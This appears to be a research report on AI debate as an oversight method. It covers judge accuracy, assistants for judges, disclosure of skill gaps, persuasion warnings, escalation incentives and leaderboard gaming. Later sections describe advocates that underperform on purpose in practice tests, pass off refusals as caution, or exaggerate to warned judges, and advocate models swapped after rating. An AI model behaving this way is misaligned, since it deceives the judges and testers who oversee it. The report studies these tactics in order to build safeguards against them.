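In the experiment by Carro and colleagues on little-known scientific and technological developments, human judges became more accurate after reading a debate, but the results for AI judges were mixed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance (p = 0.068), and Google's small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

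The judges' starting points explain much of this difference. The researchers recruited people so that about half held a false belief about the topic, whereas the models had probably seen the relevant facts in training. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief. Most of the models had little to learn from the debate and could easily become less accurate. After the debate, the five commercial models were still right 79% to 96% of the time, compared with 57.6% for people, so the experiment doesn't show that people are better judges. But it does show that a model can abandon a correct answer after a debate, which is a serious weakness if one advocate is unusually persuasive.

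AI judges look better in other work. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had two copies of GPT-4o debate claims about COVID-19 and required them to cite reference sources. Human judges were right 63.2% of the time before the debates and 70.1% after them. AI judges did about as well by default (69.8%) and better when given human-like profiles (78.5%). The models are now old, but the contrast suggests that organisers should test the judge they plan to use.

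### Giving the judge an assistant

A judge who can't check evidence alone might do better with an AI assistant. The closest test is a version of the experiment by Carro and colleagues in which human judges discussed the debate with two AI models before giving a final answer. The judges' accuracy was 50.5% at the start, 54.3% after the debate and 57.1% after the discussion, but neither increase was statistically significant. However, each model was told to argue for one of the two answers, so both were additional advocates rather than neutral assistants.

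A single assistant that gives its own opinion could seriously mislead the judge. Rahman and colleagues also tested a lone adviser, which had the same kind of sources as the debaters and argued for the wrong answer about half the time. In the 140 sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, the judge still had the right answer at the end only 49% of the time. An adviser's citations evidently don't protect a judge who hears no opposing case, and a mistaken assistant would put the judge in much the same position.

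The judge's assistant should find passages and leave the verdict to the judge. For each disputed claim, it could show the passages that support or contradict the claim, with enough of the surrounding text to judge their meaning. The judge should record a provisional view before using the assistant, so that the organisers can see how often its help changes that view.

An assistant that does give opinions has to be better than the judge at recognising right answers. In the successful pairings studied by Elasky and colleagues, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's. If a judge follows an assistant that closely, the assistant is effectively deciding the case, so the organisers should choose and test it as carefully as they would a judge.

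Adding more human judges may be a simpler form of help. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers, weighting each by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the people discuss the debate didn't raise accuracy further. A group vote can't reveal a false quotation, but it reduces the effect of one judge's inattention. Inattention by judges contributed to 25% of the wrong verdicts in the debates that Khan and colleagues analysed.

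### When checking narrows the gap

The rating example from earlier shows how checking could help or harm. With a strength gap of 200 points, the judge in that example is right 70.5% of the time. If half of the gap comes from false claims and the tool exposes them all, the gap falls to 100 points and accuracy rises to 74.5%. Suppose instead that the stronger advocate says nothing false but is much better at finding impressive facts. If the tool leads the judge to rely more on confirmed facts, the gap might grow to 300 points, and accuracy would fall to about 65%.

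The first outcome is more likely when the source covers the disputed facts and the organisers check every important claim. The second is more likely when the judge has only a few checks and counts every confirmed claim in favour of the advocate who made it. To discourage this, the organisers can require an advocate to explain, before each check, why the claim would be less likely if the other answer were correct, since a claim that is equally likely under both answers isn't worth checking.

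The organisers can also use the tool to help the weaker advocate find evidence, not just to confirm the passages that an advocate has chosen. The tool could search the source for everything relevant to a disputed point and send the same results to both sides before they write their next arguments. This would address the poor choice of quotations that Khan and colleagues often found. A stronger advocate would probably still use the results better, but it could no longer win merely because its opponent had missed a relevant passage.

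To find out which problem a pair of advocates has, the tester should look at the practice debates in which the stronger advocate argued for the wrong answer without making any false claims. If the judge is often wrong in those debates, checking more claims won't help, and the weaker side needs better evidence or a better advocate.

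## Telling the judge about the gap

Organisers who can't close the gap between two advocates can still tell the judge about it. Disclosure takes almost no effort and leaves both sides free to argue as well as they can. The judge may also need it, because people don't reliably notice a gap on their own. In Project Deal, people whose agents got worse prices rated their deals just as fair as other participants rated theirs.

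No published experiment seems to have tested whether judges reach better verdicts when told that one of two AI debaters is stronger. Carro and colleagues suggested something similar, telling human judges that models argue more persuasively for positions they already believe, but did not test it. The closest evidence comes from studies of single AI persuaders and of human advisers with a financial interest. It shows how people react to a warning, but gives little indication of whether a warned judge would pick the right side more often.

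### What the organisers can disclose

The organisers can give the judge anything from a vague caution to an exact rule.

| Form | Example | What the judge can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | "One of these advocates may be more persuasive than the other." | Trust any win slightly less |
| Naming the stronger side | "Advocate A is more persuasive than advocate B." | Trust A's wins less and B's wins more, by an unknown amount |
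| Giving the rating | "A is 200 points stronger than B." | Work out how much to adjust, if the judge also knows the truth advantage |
| Instruction | "Find for A only if you are more than 76% confident that it is right." | Apply the rule |

A rating means little to a judge who has never used the scale. The organisers could instead report how often each advocate was right when it won a practice debate, which is the figure the judge needs. The instruction in the last row is a verdict offset that the judge applies, so its effect depends on whether the judge is willing and able to follow it.

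### What an ideal judge would do

Suppose again that every advocate has a truth advantage of 200 points, that A is 200 points stronger than B, and that each is equally likely to have the right answer. In 200 debates, A has the right answer in 100 and wins about 91 of those. It also wins 50 of the 100 in which it has the wrong answer. So when A wins, it is right 91 times out of 141, or 65% of the time. B wins the other 59 debates and is right in 50 of them, or 85%.

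A judge who thought the advocates were equal would be 76% confident in either winner. That is too much confidence in A and too little in B, and the error grows with the gap:

| Strength gap (points) | Chance that the stronger side is right when it wins | Chance that the weaker side is right when it wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 100 | 70% | 81% |
| 200 | 65% | 85% |
| 400 | 56% | 89% |

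But the winner is more likely to be right than the loser in every row. This holds for any gap, provided that arguing for the truth is an advantage and each side is equally likely to be right before the debate. A judge who knows only who won should therefore still find for the winner, so disclosing the gap corrects the judge's confidence without changing the verdict. When the gap is 200 points, that verdict will be right 70.5% of the time.

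Correct confidence is still useful when a mistake would do serious harm. Suppose a regulator will fine the losing company only if it is at least 75% sure of the verdict. If it doesn't know about the gap, it fines somebody after every debate, and 29.5% of the fines are wrong. If it does know, it issues a fine only when the weaker advocate has won, and 15% of the fines are wrong. Awkwardly, the company with the weaker advocate is then never fined.

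Knowing about the gap can change the verdict if the judge has other evidence. Suppose the records in the software dispute already make B's answer twice as likely as A's, and then A wins the debate. A judge who believes the advocates are equal should put the probability that A is right at 61%, while one who knows about the gap should put it at 48% and find for B.

Who chose the advocates is also evidence. If companies with bad cases usually hire the better advocate, a win by that advocate means less. In the example, if the stronger side has the right answer less than about 35% of the time, the judge should find against it even when it wins the debate. The debate would then have no effect on the verdict, so organisers would need a different remedy.

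The judge can also change its verdict if it can tell a narrow win from a decisive one. With perfect judgement, it would reach the 76% accuracy of an ideal verdict offset. Disclosure could improve verdicts mainly in this way, but only if the judge can gauge the margin and discount it by about the right amount.

### Warnings that an AI is trying to persuade

A short warning can noticeably reduce how far an AI moves people's opinions. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Participants rated their political attitudes before and after talking to a model instructed to change those attitudes. Before the conversation, some read that language models aren't always accurate or balanced, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively.

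In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The researchers combined each person's answers to four attitude questions and their choice between two charities into a score out of 100. The warning reduced the model's influence on this score by 1.81 points (95% interval 0.74 to 2.89).

In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with xAI's Grok 4.5. One group read the general warning. Another also read that "the AI was instructed to persuade you to AGREE" (or to disagree) with the question. The general warning reduced the change in attitude by 3.23 points (−0.04 to 6.51) and the specific one by 3.50 (0.06 to 6.93). The difference between the two warnings could easily be chance (p = 0.86), but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit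 from naming the direction.

Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48% (37% to 60%). The true figure could be lower, because when they pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings' effect was 2.06 points, about a quarter of the average 8.4-point change among people who had no warning. The two calculations weight the issues differently, and the 8.4 is very uncertain (0.5 to 16.3). The paper has not yet been peer reviewed. But the warning clearly had some effect, and it did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI as a whole.

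Another experiment found no detectable effect from announcing that an AI would try to persuade. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 for three rounds. In the standard version, belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 0–100 scale. Another 132 people first read that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was false, and their belief fell by 9.1 points. After adjusting for starting beliefs, the announcement changed the effect by −1.79 points (interval −6.11 to 2.48). Telling people they would debate the AI also made no detectable difference (0.65 points, interval −3.62 to 4.86).

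A warning that removed a quarter of the effect, or 2.7 points, would fit both papers, because Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of at least about six or seven points, more than half of the whole effect. Their announcement was also weaker than the political warnings. It didn't mention selective or biased information, and the same notice described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental".

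The subject matter may also partly explain the difference. The AI in the second experiment argued against conspiracy theories, so it usually had the better case and plenty of evidence. When the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. People who distrusted AI were somewhat harder to persuade, but even those with fairly low trust changed their minds substantially. A judge who is told that an advocate is strong could likewise still accept good evidence from it. However, Orchinik and Rand found that the warning's effect did not vary significantly across conversations, including those that used facts and those that used emotional appeals. There is therefore no direct evidence that warnings make people discount rhetoric without also discounting evidence.

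Neither experiment closely matches debate. A person chatting with an AI may not realize that it is trying to win, so they can learn something from a warning. A debate judge already knows that both advocates are trying to win and which answer each is defending, but not that one advocate is more skilled. Nobody has tested a warning about that difference in skill.

### Labels saying that an AI wrote the argument

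Telling people only that an argument came from an AI seems to do very little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

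The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Support rose by 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human one (interval from 2.89 less to 0.80 more), and the AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points, −1.73 to 1.96). Disbelief in the AI label can't explain these small differences, because 94.6% of those who saw it accepted it. The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm opinions, to give any effect of the labels the best chance of appearing. However, older people responded less to the AI label than to the human one.

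Earlier results varied more. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human, especially when the human was described as an expert. In another, people thought less of an adviser once they knew it was an AI but were just as willing to use its advice. The second result matters for organisers because a judge may say that it trusts an advocate less and still decide the same way.

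In a debate between two AI systems, the label would apply equally to both sides. It would give the judge no reason to treat them differently, so organisers shouldn't count it as disclosing a strength gap.

### When disclosure makes the advice worse

A warning can also change what the adviser says. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can leave the person being advised worse off. Their experiment used 147 students and six jars of coins (Cain's dissertation of the same title describes it in full). Some students estimated the value of the coins in each jar after seeing it for about ten seconds from three feet away, and they earned more for accurate estimates. The others acted as advisers, who examined each jar closely and sent an estimator a suggested value.

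Some of these advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. The rest earned more when it was too high, and for about half of those, a note in bold type under the suggestion disclosed this conflict to the estimator. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with a conflict suggested $20.16 when it was undisclosed and $24.16 when it was disclosed. The estimators allowed for the disclosed conflict a little. The average distance between the suggestion and the estimate grew by about $2.50, which could be chance (p = 0.11), but the suggestions had gone up by $4. The estimators' average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69 with disclosure.

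Cain points out a flaw in the experiment. Students tended to guess too low, so an inflated suggestion was sometimes closer to the truth than an honest one, and an estimator who discounted it could end up further away. In a second experiment, 261 people estimated the sale prices of houses, for which they had much better information. Advisers with a conflict suggested about $236,000 on average without disclosure and $255,000 with it, for houses that sold for $175,000 to $200,000. This time the discounting was significant and tended to make estimates more accurate. Even so, disclosure had a similar effect on earnings as in the first experiment, where estimators earned less and advisers earned more.

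Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers may expect the listener to discount their advice and inflate it to compensate. They may also feel that it is acceptable to mislead a listener who has been warned. The second reason may not apply to an AI advocate, which may have no scruples about exaggerating, but training it to win could teach it to compensate for a sceptical judge. The organisers can prevent it from reacting to the disclosure during a debate by telling the judge about the gap only after the last argument. A supplier that knows disclosure is routine could still train its advocate to exaggerate from the start.

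People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain describes an unpublished test in which 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to guess high, and others from someone who wanted them to guess low. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings had no significant effect, even though accurate answers improved the students' chances of winning $100.

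Disclosure has worked better in other experiments. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that it works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A strong advocate is a harder case because it may say nothing false. The judge then has no particular statement to reject and must decide how far to discount an argument that looks sound.

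### Discounting too little or too much

A judge who ignores the disclosure does no worse than one who never received it, unless the advocates have changed their arguments in response, but overreacting to it can make the judge less accurate. Suppose the judge in the example, out of general suspicion, reverses a quarter of the stronger advocate's wins regardless of how decisive they were. Overall accuracy falls from 70.5% to 65%, and accuracy when the stronger advocate has the right answer falls from 91% to 68%.

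This makes the political experiments hard to interpret. A warning that halves an AI's influence is good when the AI is misleading people and bad when it is correcting them. Orchinik and Rand chose contested issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, so their results can't show which the AI was doing. They call for research on how to resist manipulation while still benefiting from accurate AI. For the same reason, organisers can't judge a disclosure by how much it reduces the stronger advocate's win rate.

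The organisers can check for overreaction by asking the judge for a verdict and a confidence level both before and after disclosing the gap. If a judge with 90% confidence in the stronger side switches after hearing about a gap of 200 points, it has overreacted, because an ideal judge would lower its confidence only to about 74%. A judge whose confidence never changes has ignored the disclosure. This check assumes the judge's stated confidence is reliable, which the organisers should test in practice debates.

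All of these studies tested people. An AI judge might apply a numerical rule more faithfully, but Khan and colleagues found that AI judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations even when told not to. Organisers therefore shouldn't assume that an AI judge will follow the rule.

### When a sceptical judge can rely on the parties

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) analyses how much a judge needs to know before it can rely on parties who want to influence it, when they can withhold information but can't falsify it. If the judge understands the subject and knows what each party wants, it may not need competition between them. It can assume the worst about anything a party leaves out, which gives that party a reason to reveal anything better. A judge that is naive or badly informed can't generally rely on competition to bring out the truth. But if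 the parties' interests are opposed enough, competition can reduce or even remove the judge's need for sophistication and prior knowledge.

When advocates are unequal, the weaker one may not have found the evidence that would expose its opponent. It then can't reveal that evidence, even though debate seems to favour disclosure because one side's win is the other's loss.

As with the burden of proof, silence is harder to interpret when the judge doesn't know what evidence a party has. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller whose product did badly in a test can stay silent and pass for one whose test was inconclusive. If half of all products are good and 30% of tests are inconclusive, a silent seller's product has a 23% chance of being good.

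Knowing which advocate is stronger can help the judge interpret such a silence. In the holiday example, Bob doesn't answer Alice's objection about the passport. Suppose the judge thinks there is an even chance that a good answer exists. If Bob finds a good answer 90% of the time when there is one, his silence makes it 91% likely that there is none. If he finds it only half the time, the figure is 67%. A judge who knows that Bob is the weaker advocate should therefore hold the silence against him less, and could look for an answer elsewhere before ruling out Bali.

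If the practice debates show that B often misses good replies, the organisers could tell the judge this and explain that an unanswered point by A is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. This would probably be more useful than telling the judge to "be sceptical of A", because the judge would discount only the points that depend on the gap and could still give full weight to a document that A has produced.

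### An experiment that would settle it

A test of disclosure has the same basic requirements as a test of any other remedy, but researchers must also know the gap between the advocates. They would record the debates once and show the same transcripts to every group of judges, so that any difference in the verdicts must come from the disclosure.

One group of judges would receive no disclosure, and each of the others would receive one of the four forms. Another group should receive the practice record as plain figures, such as A being right in 65% of its wins and B in 85%. It would also help to give some judges debates between equal advocates, tell them falsely that one is stronger, and explain the deception afterwards. If those judges turned against the side described as stronger, the shift would measure the effect of the label alone.

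The size of such a study depends on which effect it is meant to detect. If judges used the disclosure ideally, about 100 verdicts per group with the stronger side right, and 100 with the weaker side right, would usually be enough to detect the change in each kind of debate. Detecting the overall improvement, which is only 5.5 percentage points in the example, would take about 1,000 verdicts per group. Real judges will probably improve less than ideal ones, so the study would need to be even larger. It would be sensible to screen all the forms of disclosure with AI judges, then use human judges to compare the best form with no disclosure.

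In a second stage, the researchers would run new debates in which the stronger advocate knows that the judge has received a warning, and count how many claims it makes and how many are false. If it exaggerated as the advisers did with the coins, a disclosure that worked on the recorded transcripts might fail in a live debate.

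## Whether the remedies survive commercial incentives

Every remedy described so far works only if both sides follow the rules. Researchers who run their own advocates can assume they will, but a company facing a large fine or the loss of a contract has good reason to look for ways to evade the rules. So it matters who pays for a remedy, who gains by evading it, whether anyone can detect the evasion, and who can punish it.

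### Why both sides escalate

In an invented dispute, two companies compete for a prize of 100. Each can send a basic advocate for free or a full-strength one, which is 200 points stronger and costs 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, neither company has the better case, so equal advocates each win half the time and an advocate with a 200-point lead wins 76%.

| | B holds back | B uses full strength |
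|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 24, B gets 66 |
| A uses full strength | A gets 66, B gets 24 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

A is 16 better off at full strength whatever B does, since it gets 66 instead of 50 if B holds back and 40 instead of 24 if B doesn't. The same is true of B, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both pay for full strength and get 40, though each would get 50 if both held back.

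A penalty changes the result only if it costs an evader more than 16 on average. If the organisers catch one evader in five, the fine must be more than 80, which is most of the prize. If they catch nearly all evaders, a deposit of 20 is enough. Full strength raises a company's chance of winning by 26 percentage points, which is worth more than 10 only if the prize is more than about 38. Small disputes may therefore need no enforcement.

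This race is a bigger risk to the companies than to the judge. When both sides use full strength, they are evenly matched again, so the judge should be at least as accurate as if both had held back, but the companies have wasted a combined 20. Verdicts become less accurate when only one side escalates, whether because the other can't afford to or chooses not to.

That side may well be in the wrong. Suppose one company has the better case and arguing for the truth is worth 200 points. If only the company in the right uses full strength, its chance of winning rises from 76% to 91%, a gain of about 5 after paying for the advocate. If only the company in the wrong does so, its chance rises from 24% to 50%, a net gain of 16.

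### What happened when both sides could hire lawyers

The best evidence on how people behave in this position comes from arbitration between human parties. Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013), in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, studied pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their police and fire workers from 1978 to 1995. Each side proposed a pay rise, and the arbitrator had to choose one proposal or the other without compromise. The employers won this share of the 814 cases:

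| | Union without a lawyer | Union with a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Employer without a lawyer | 41% (61 cases) | 19% (253 cases) |
| Employer with a lawyer | 71% (79 cases) | 45% (421 cases) |

Having a lawyer helped a side greatly when the other side had none. When both sides had lawyers, employers won about as often as when neither did, and the difference between 41% and 45% is not statistically significant. On the rating scale used for advocates, being the only side with a lawyer was worth about 190 points to the union and 220 to the employer, so the 200 points in the invented example are plausible.

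Lawyers' fees were small compared with the stakes. A lawyer cost the union about $5,000 per case and the employer up to $15,000, while a permanent 1% pay rise was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 for each officer. Ashenfelter and colleagues estimated that a group of five to ten workers was enough to make a lawyer worthwhile for either side. Both sides used lawyers in 30% of cases in 1978 and in 67% from 1990 to 1995. By the end of that period, each side was hiring one about 90% of the time.

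Lawyers may have turned down weak cases, so their clients may have won because their cases were stronger. This is less of a worry in a pay dispute than in most others, because a lawyer can strengthen the case by talking the client into a more reasonable proposal. When the researchers controlled for the proposals and the year, a lawyer still raised either side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points. They also cite a few experiments in other kinds of proceedings that offered people lawyers at random, which mostly found that a lawyer helped. But there is no correct pay rise, so the study can't show whether lawyers made the arbitrators' decisions worse.

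Lawyers may have done some good at first. From 1978 to 1983, employers with lawyers proposed pay rises more than half a percentage point closer to what the union wanted. Ashenfelter and colleagues take this as a sign that lawyers moderated their clients' expectations, though the effect later disappeared. An AI advocate that told its company to settle a hopeless case would be similarly useful, and handicaps should not discourage such advice.

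Higher fees can weaken the temptation to hire a lawyer. Ashenfelter and colleagues also report results from a court-run arbitration scheme in Pittsburgh, where plaintiffs received 60% of what they claimed if neither side had a lawyer and 82% if only the plaintiff did. If the lawyer took a third of the award, that plaintiff would keep 55%, less than the 60% received when neither side had one. If the defendant had a lawyer, however, the plaintiff kept 43% after the fee with a lawyer and 24% without one. A plaintiff would therefore have done best without a lawyer if the defendant also went without, and a believable promise to do so might have been enough to keep the plaintiff from hiring one.

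AI advocates probably resemble the New Jersey case more, since extra drafts cost very little compared with a commercial contract. But restraint is harder for them than in either case, because a transcript doesn't show how many drafts an advocate threw away, so a cautious company will assume that its rival is using full strength. The New Jersey disputes lasted for months, and each side could see whether the other had hired a lawyer and respond.

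### Where each remedy is open to evasion

| Remedy | Who bears the cost | Who gains by evading it | Can anyone see the evasion? | Who can punish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity certificate | Whoever pays for the practice debates | An advocate that hides its strength | Only over many disputes | The tester, by withdrawing the certificate |
| Word limit | The stronger side | The stronger side | Yes, a program can count words | The organisers, by rejecting the argument |
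| Limit on drafts | The stronger side | The stronger side | Only if the organisers run the advocate | The organisers |
| Verdict offset | The stronger side | An advocate that hides its strength | Only over many disputes | The organisers, by raising the offset |
| Cross-examination | Both sides, in time and computing | The side with something to hide | Evasive answers yes, substituted copies no | The judge, by disregarding the claim |
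| Verification tool | The owner of the tool | The side that holds the records | Invented quotations yes, deleted records seldom | A buyer, regulator or court |
| Disclosure | Almost nobody | An advocate that hides its strength | Only over many disputes | The organisers, by correcting the record |

Organisers can easily enforce word limits and check quotations because everything they need is in the transcript. The stronger side can't evade these rules unnoticed and has a lot to lose from them, so it will oppose them openly. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI persuader held to human length and speed lost its whole lead over trained debaters. A company with that kind of lead will argue, sometimes correctly, that a word limit keeps the judge from hearing its evidence.

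Unlike the other handicaps, a verdict offset can remove the incentive to escalate. If it cancels the gap accurately, a company that escalates alone wins only half the time and gets 40, instead of the 50 it would get by holding back. The offset doesn't have to be exact. With 70 of the 200 points left uncancelled, the company wins 60% of the time and gets 50, so it still gains nothing by escalating.

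But fully offsetting the stronger side's advantage gives companies no reason to pay for a good advocate. Both sides might then use cheap ones, and the judge would read two poor cases. This would make verdicts worse if the advantage of arguing for the truth grows with the advocates' strength, as it did in one of the two tournaments that tested for this. Offsetting most of the gap seems a sensible compromise.

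### Gaming the rating

Offsets, certificates and disclosures all depend on a rating, which companies may try to distort. A company that sells advocates wants a high rating, while one that expects a handicap wants a low one. Organisers can make these motives conflict by publishing a single rating and using it for every purpose, so that an advocate that underperforms to escape a handicap also looks bad to customers. This won't deter a company that builds an advocate only for its own disputes, because it has no customers to lose.

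Suppose such an advocate underperforms by 200 points in the practice debates and is certified as equal to a much weaker rival. It will then beat that rival in 76% of real disputes. If the organisers investigate any certified advocate that wins at least 15 of its first 20 disputes, they will catch this one about two times in three and wrongly suspect an evenly matched advocate about 2% of the time. A company that settles its weak cases will also win most of the rest, so a run of wins justifies a new test but not a fine.

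An advocate that declines doubtful arguments gets a lower rating, so underperformance can also pass for good behaviour. A supplier could train its advocate to decline such arguments in practice debates, then instruct it differently for the real dispute. The supplier could call the refusals caution, and that may even be true. Counting refusals separately helps, but the surest protection is for the organisers to use the same instructions in the real dispute as in the practice debates.

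### Testing many versions and publishing one

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models that is now called Arena, is the best-documented case of a gamed, or at least disputed, rating. Visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply, and a statistical method closely related to Elo turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests involving 243 models and found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 over the three months the researchers watched.

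Testing several versions of a model and keeping only the best score inflates its rating even if the versions are identical, because some score higher by luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. In both pairs, the margins of error are about as wide as the difference between the scores, so the experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it well.

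The size of the effect is in dispute. Singh and colleagues reported simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, which can't both be right. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models appear on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its product.

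The number of votes explains much of the difference. If a tester rates ten identical advocates from 100 debates each, the top-rated one will look about 50 points stronger than it is. With 860 debates each, the gap is about 18 points. This error comes from luck alone, and retesting the chosen version removes it. If the versions really differ, picking the best one produces a better model, which Arena considers a benefit of its service.

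The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the reply skipped the point that interested him most, that a company can publish only its highest score. This gives companies a reason to tune models for the leaderboard, and it hides how many attempts a good score took. His objection holds even if the gain from luck is only 11 points.

A company that runs many tests also learns what the judges like. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of the leaderboard's data. In an experiment, they raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training mixture from 0 to 70%, and its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that this benchmark has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. The objection is fair, but the result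 still matters for certifying debaters, because a parity test would probably also use an AI judge and a limited stock of questions.

Singh and colleagues recommended that the leaderboard publish every score permanently and limit each company to, say, three private versions at a time. Arena made a milder promise to label a published score "provisional" if the company has tested more than ten versions in parallel, until 2,000 new votes have come in after release. A parity test should be stricter than either. The supplier should name one version before the test starts, and the tester should publish the number of earlier attempts with the result.

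### Changing the advocate after the test

A rating is no use if the model that debates is not the one that was rated. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed that the version on the public leaderboard was the one customers could use. This had become a public issue with Llama 4. The leaderboard's organisers said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They added the publicly available version and changed their policy. They described the episode as a matter of interpretation, so it may have involved no intent to deceive.

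The same thing could easily happen in a dispute, where the supplier may have a new model that is better at everything and not want to use the old one. If the supplier hands over the model itself, the organisers can check that the file hasn't changed. But most companies with a leading model won't do that, so the organisers will reach it through a connection the supplier controls. The organisers could mix a few practice questions in with the real ones and compare the answers, but a short check will catch only a large change.

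### Testers who depend on the companies they rate

The tester needs an income, and the companies with the most interest in the ratings are the ones being rated. LMArena (2026) publicly ranks AI models and says it earns revenue by selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses. It names OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models it ranks, among those it works with. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reported that annualized revenue from this service had more than tripled since December, to $100 million. Customers pay for what they use, so an unhappy lab could cut its spending quickly. This creates a conflict of interest, although none of this evidence shows that a payment has changed a ranking.

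Credit ratings show how badly such a conflict can turn out. The company that issues a bond usually pays the agency that rates it, and can switch to another agency if it expects a better rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest ratings to many mortgage securities that they later downgraded.

For debates, the simplest protection is to make the tester's payment independent of the result. Both suppliers pay the same fee into a fund, the organisers draw the tester by lot, and a second tester repeats a sample of the work without knowing the first result. The suppliers also have opposite interests in the outcome, unlike bond issuers and rating agencies. Each supplier would gladly pay someone to show that the other's advocate has been hiding its strength, so each should have the right to challenge the other's rating.

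### A host that supplies both advocates

A marketplace or arbitration body could avoid most of these problems by supplying one model to both sides, with the same documents and the same amount of computing. It would not need to rate the advocates, and it could see every draft because it would run both of them. It could also punish evasion by closing an account or keeping a deposit.

The main way round this is preparation outside the system. A company could have a stronger model write its whole case in advance and pass it to the official advocate as instructions. A length limit on instructions would help and be easy to enforce. Showing each side's factual material to the other before the debate would also help.

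The harder problem is that the host may earn more when advocates are unequal. Many marketplaces take a percentage of each sale, so they earn more when prices are higher. In Anthropic's Project Deal, sales by a stronger agent to a weaker one averaged $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two strong agents. A host taking a percentage would have earned about 30% more per mismatched sale, though differences in the items may explain part of that. A host could also profit directly from inequality by charging extra for better advocates.

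Arbitration bodies have a related weakness, because a company that brings hundreds of cases is a more valuable customer than a person who brings one. Model suppliers that charge by use also earn more from escalation, such as when both sides want sixteen drafts, and one supplier may be serving both. Ashenfelter and colleagues similarly ask whether some rules of legal procedure keep the dilemma going and so increase the demand for lawyers.

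### Buyers and regulators

A buyer choosing between two suppliers can enforce fair rules much more easily. Suppose a hospital wants new scheduling software and lets each supplier's advocate argue for its own product. The hospital wants the right answer because it will have to use the software it picks. It also decides who gets the contract, so it can require every factual claim to pass through its own verification tool and require the supplier to repay money if a claim turns out to be false. The hospital pays for the tool, but a wrong choice would probably cost far more.

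This arrangement works less well if the buyer has a stake in the verdict. For example, in a later dispute over whether the software or the hospital's staff caused a failure, the hospital should not own the tool that checks the evidence. The arrangement also fails if one supplier is so dominant that it can refuse the terms.

A regulator can impose a fair procedure on companies that would never agree to one. It can demand the logs, inspect the advocate that a company used, and set fines large enough to deter evasion even when it catches few offenders. In the earlier software dispute, a regulator could refuse to hear any advocate except the one it provides. Getting the power to do this is difficult. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet".

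### Manipulation rules are not parity rules

The closest rules concern harmful manipulation, which is a different problem. Dementaviciute and colleagues explain that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that providers of the most capable models commit to assessing. Each provider assesses whether its model could do serious harm by distorting what people believe or do. A model could pass that assessment and still be far more persuasive than the one on the other side of a dispute, while two perfectly matched models could both fail it.

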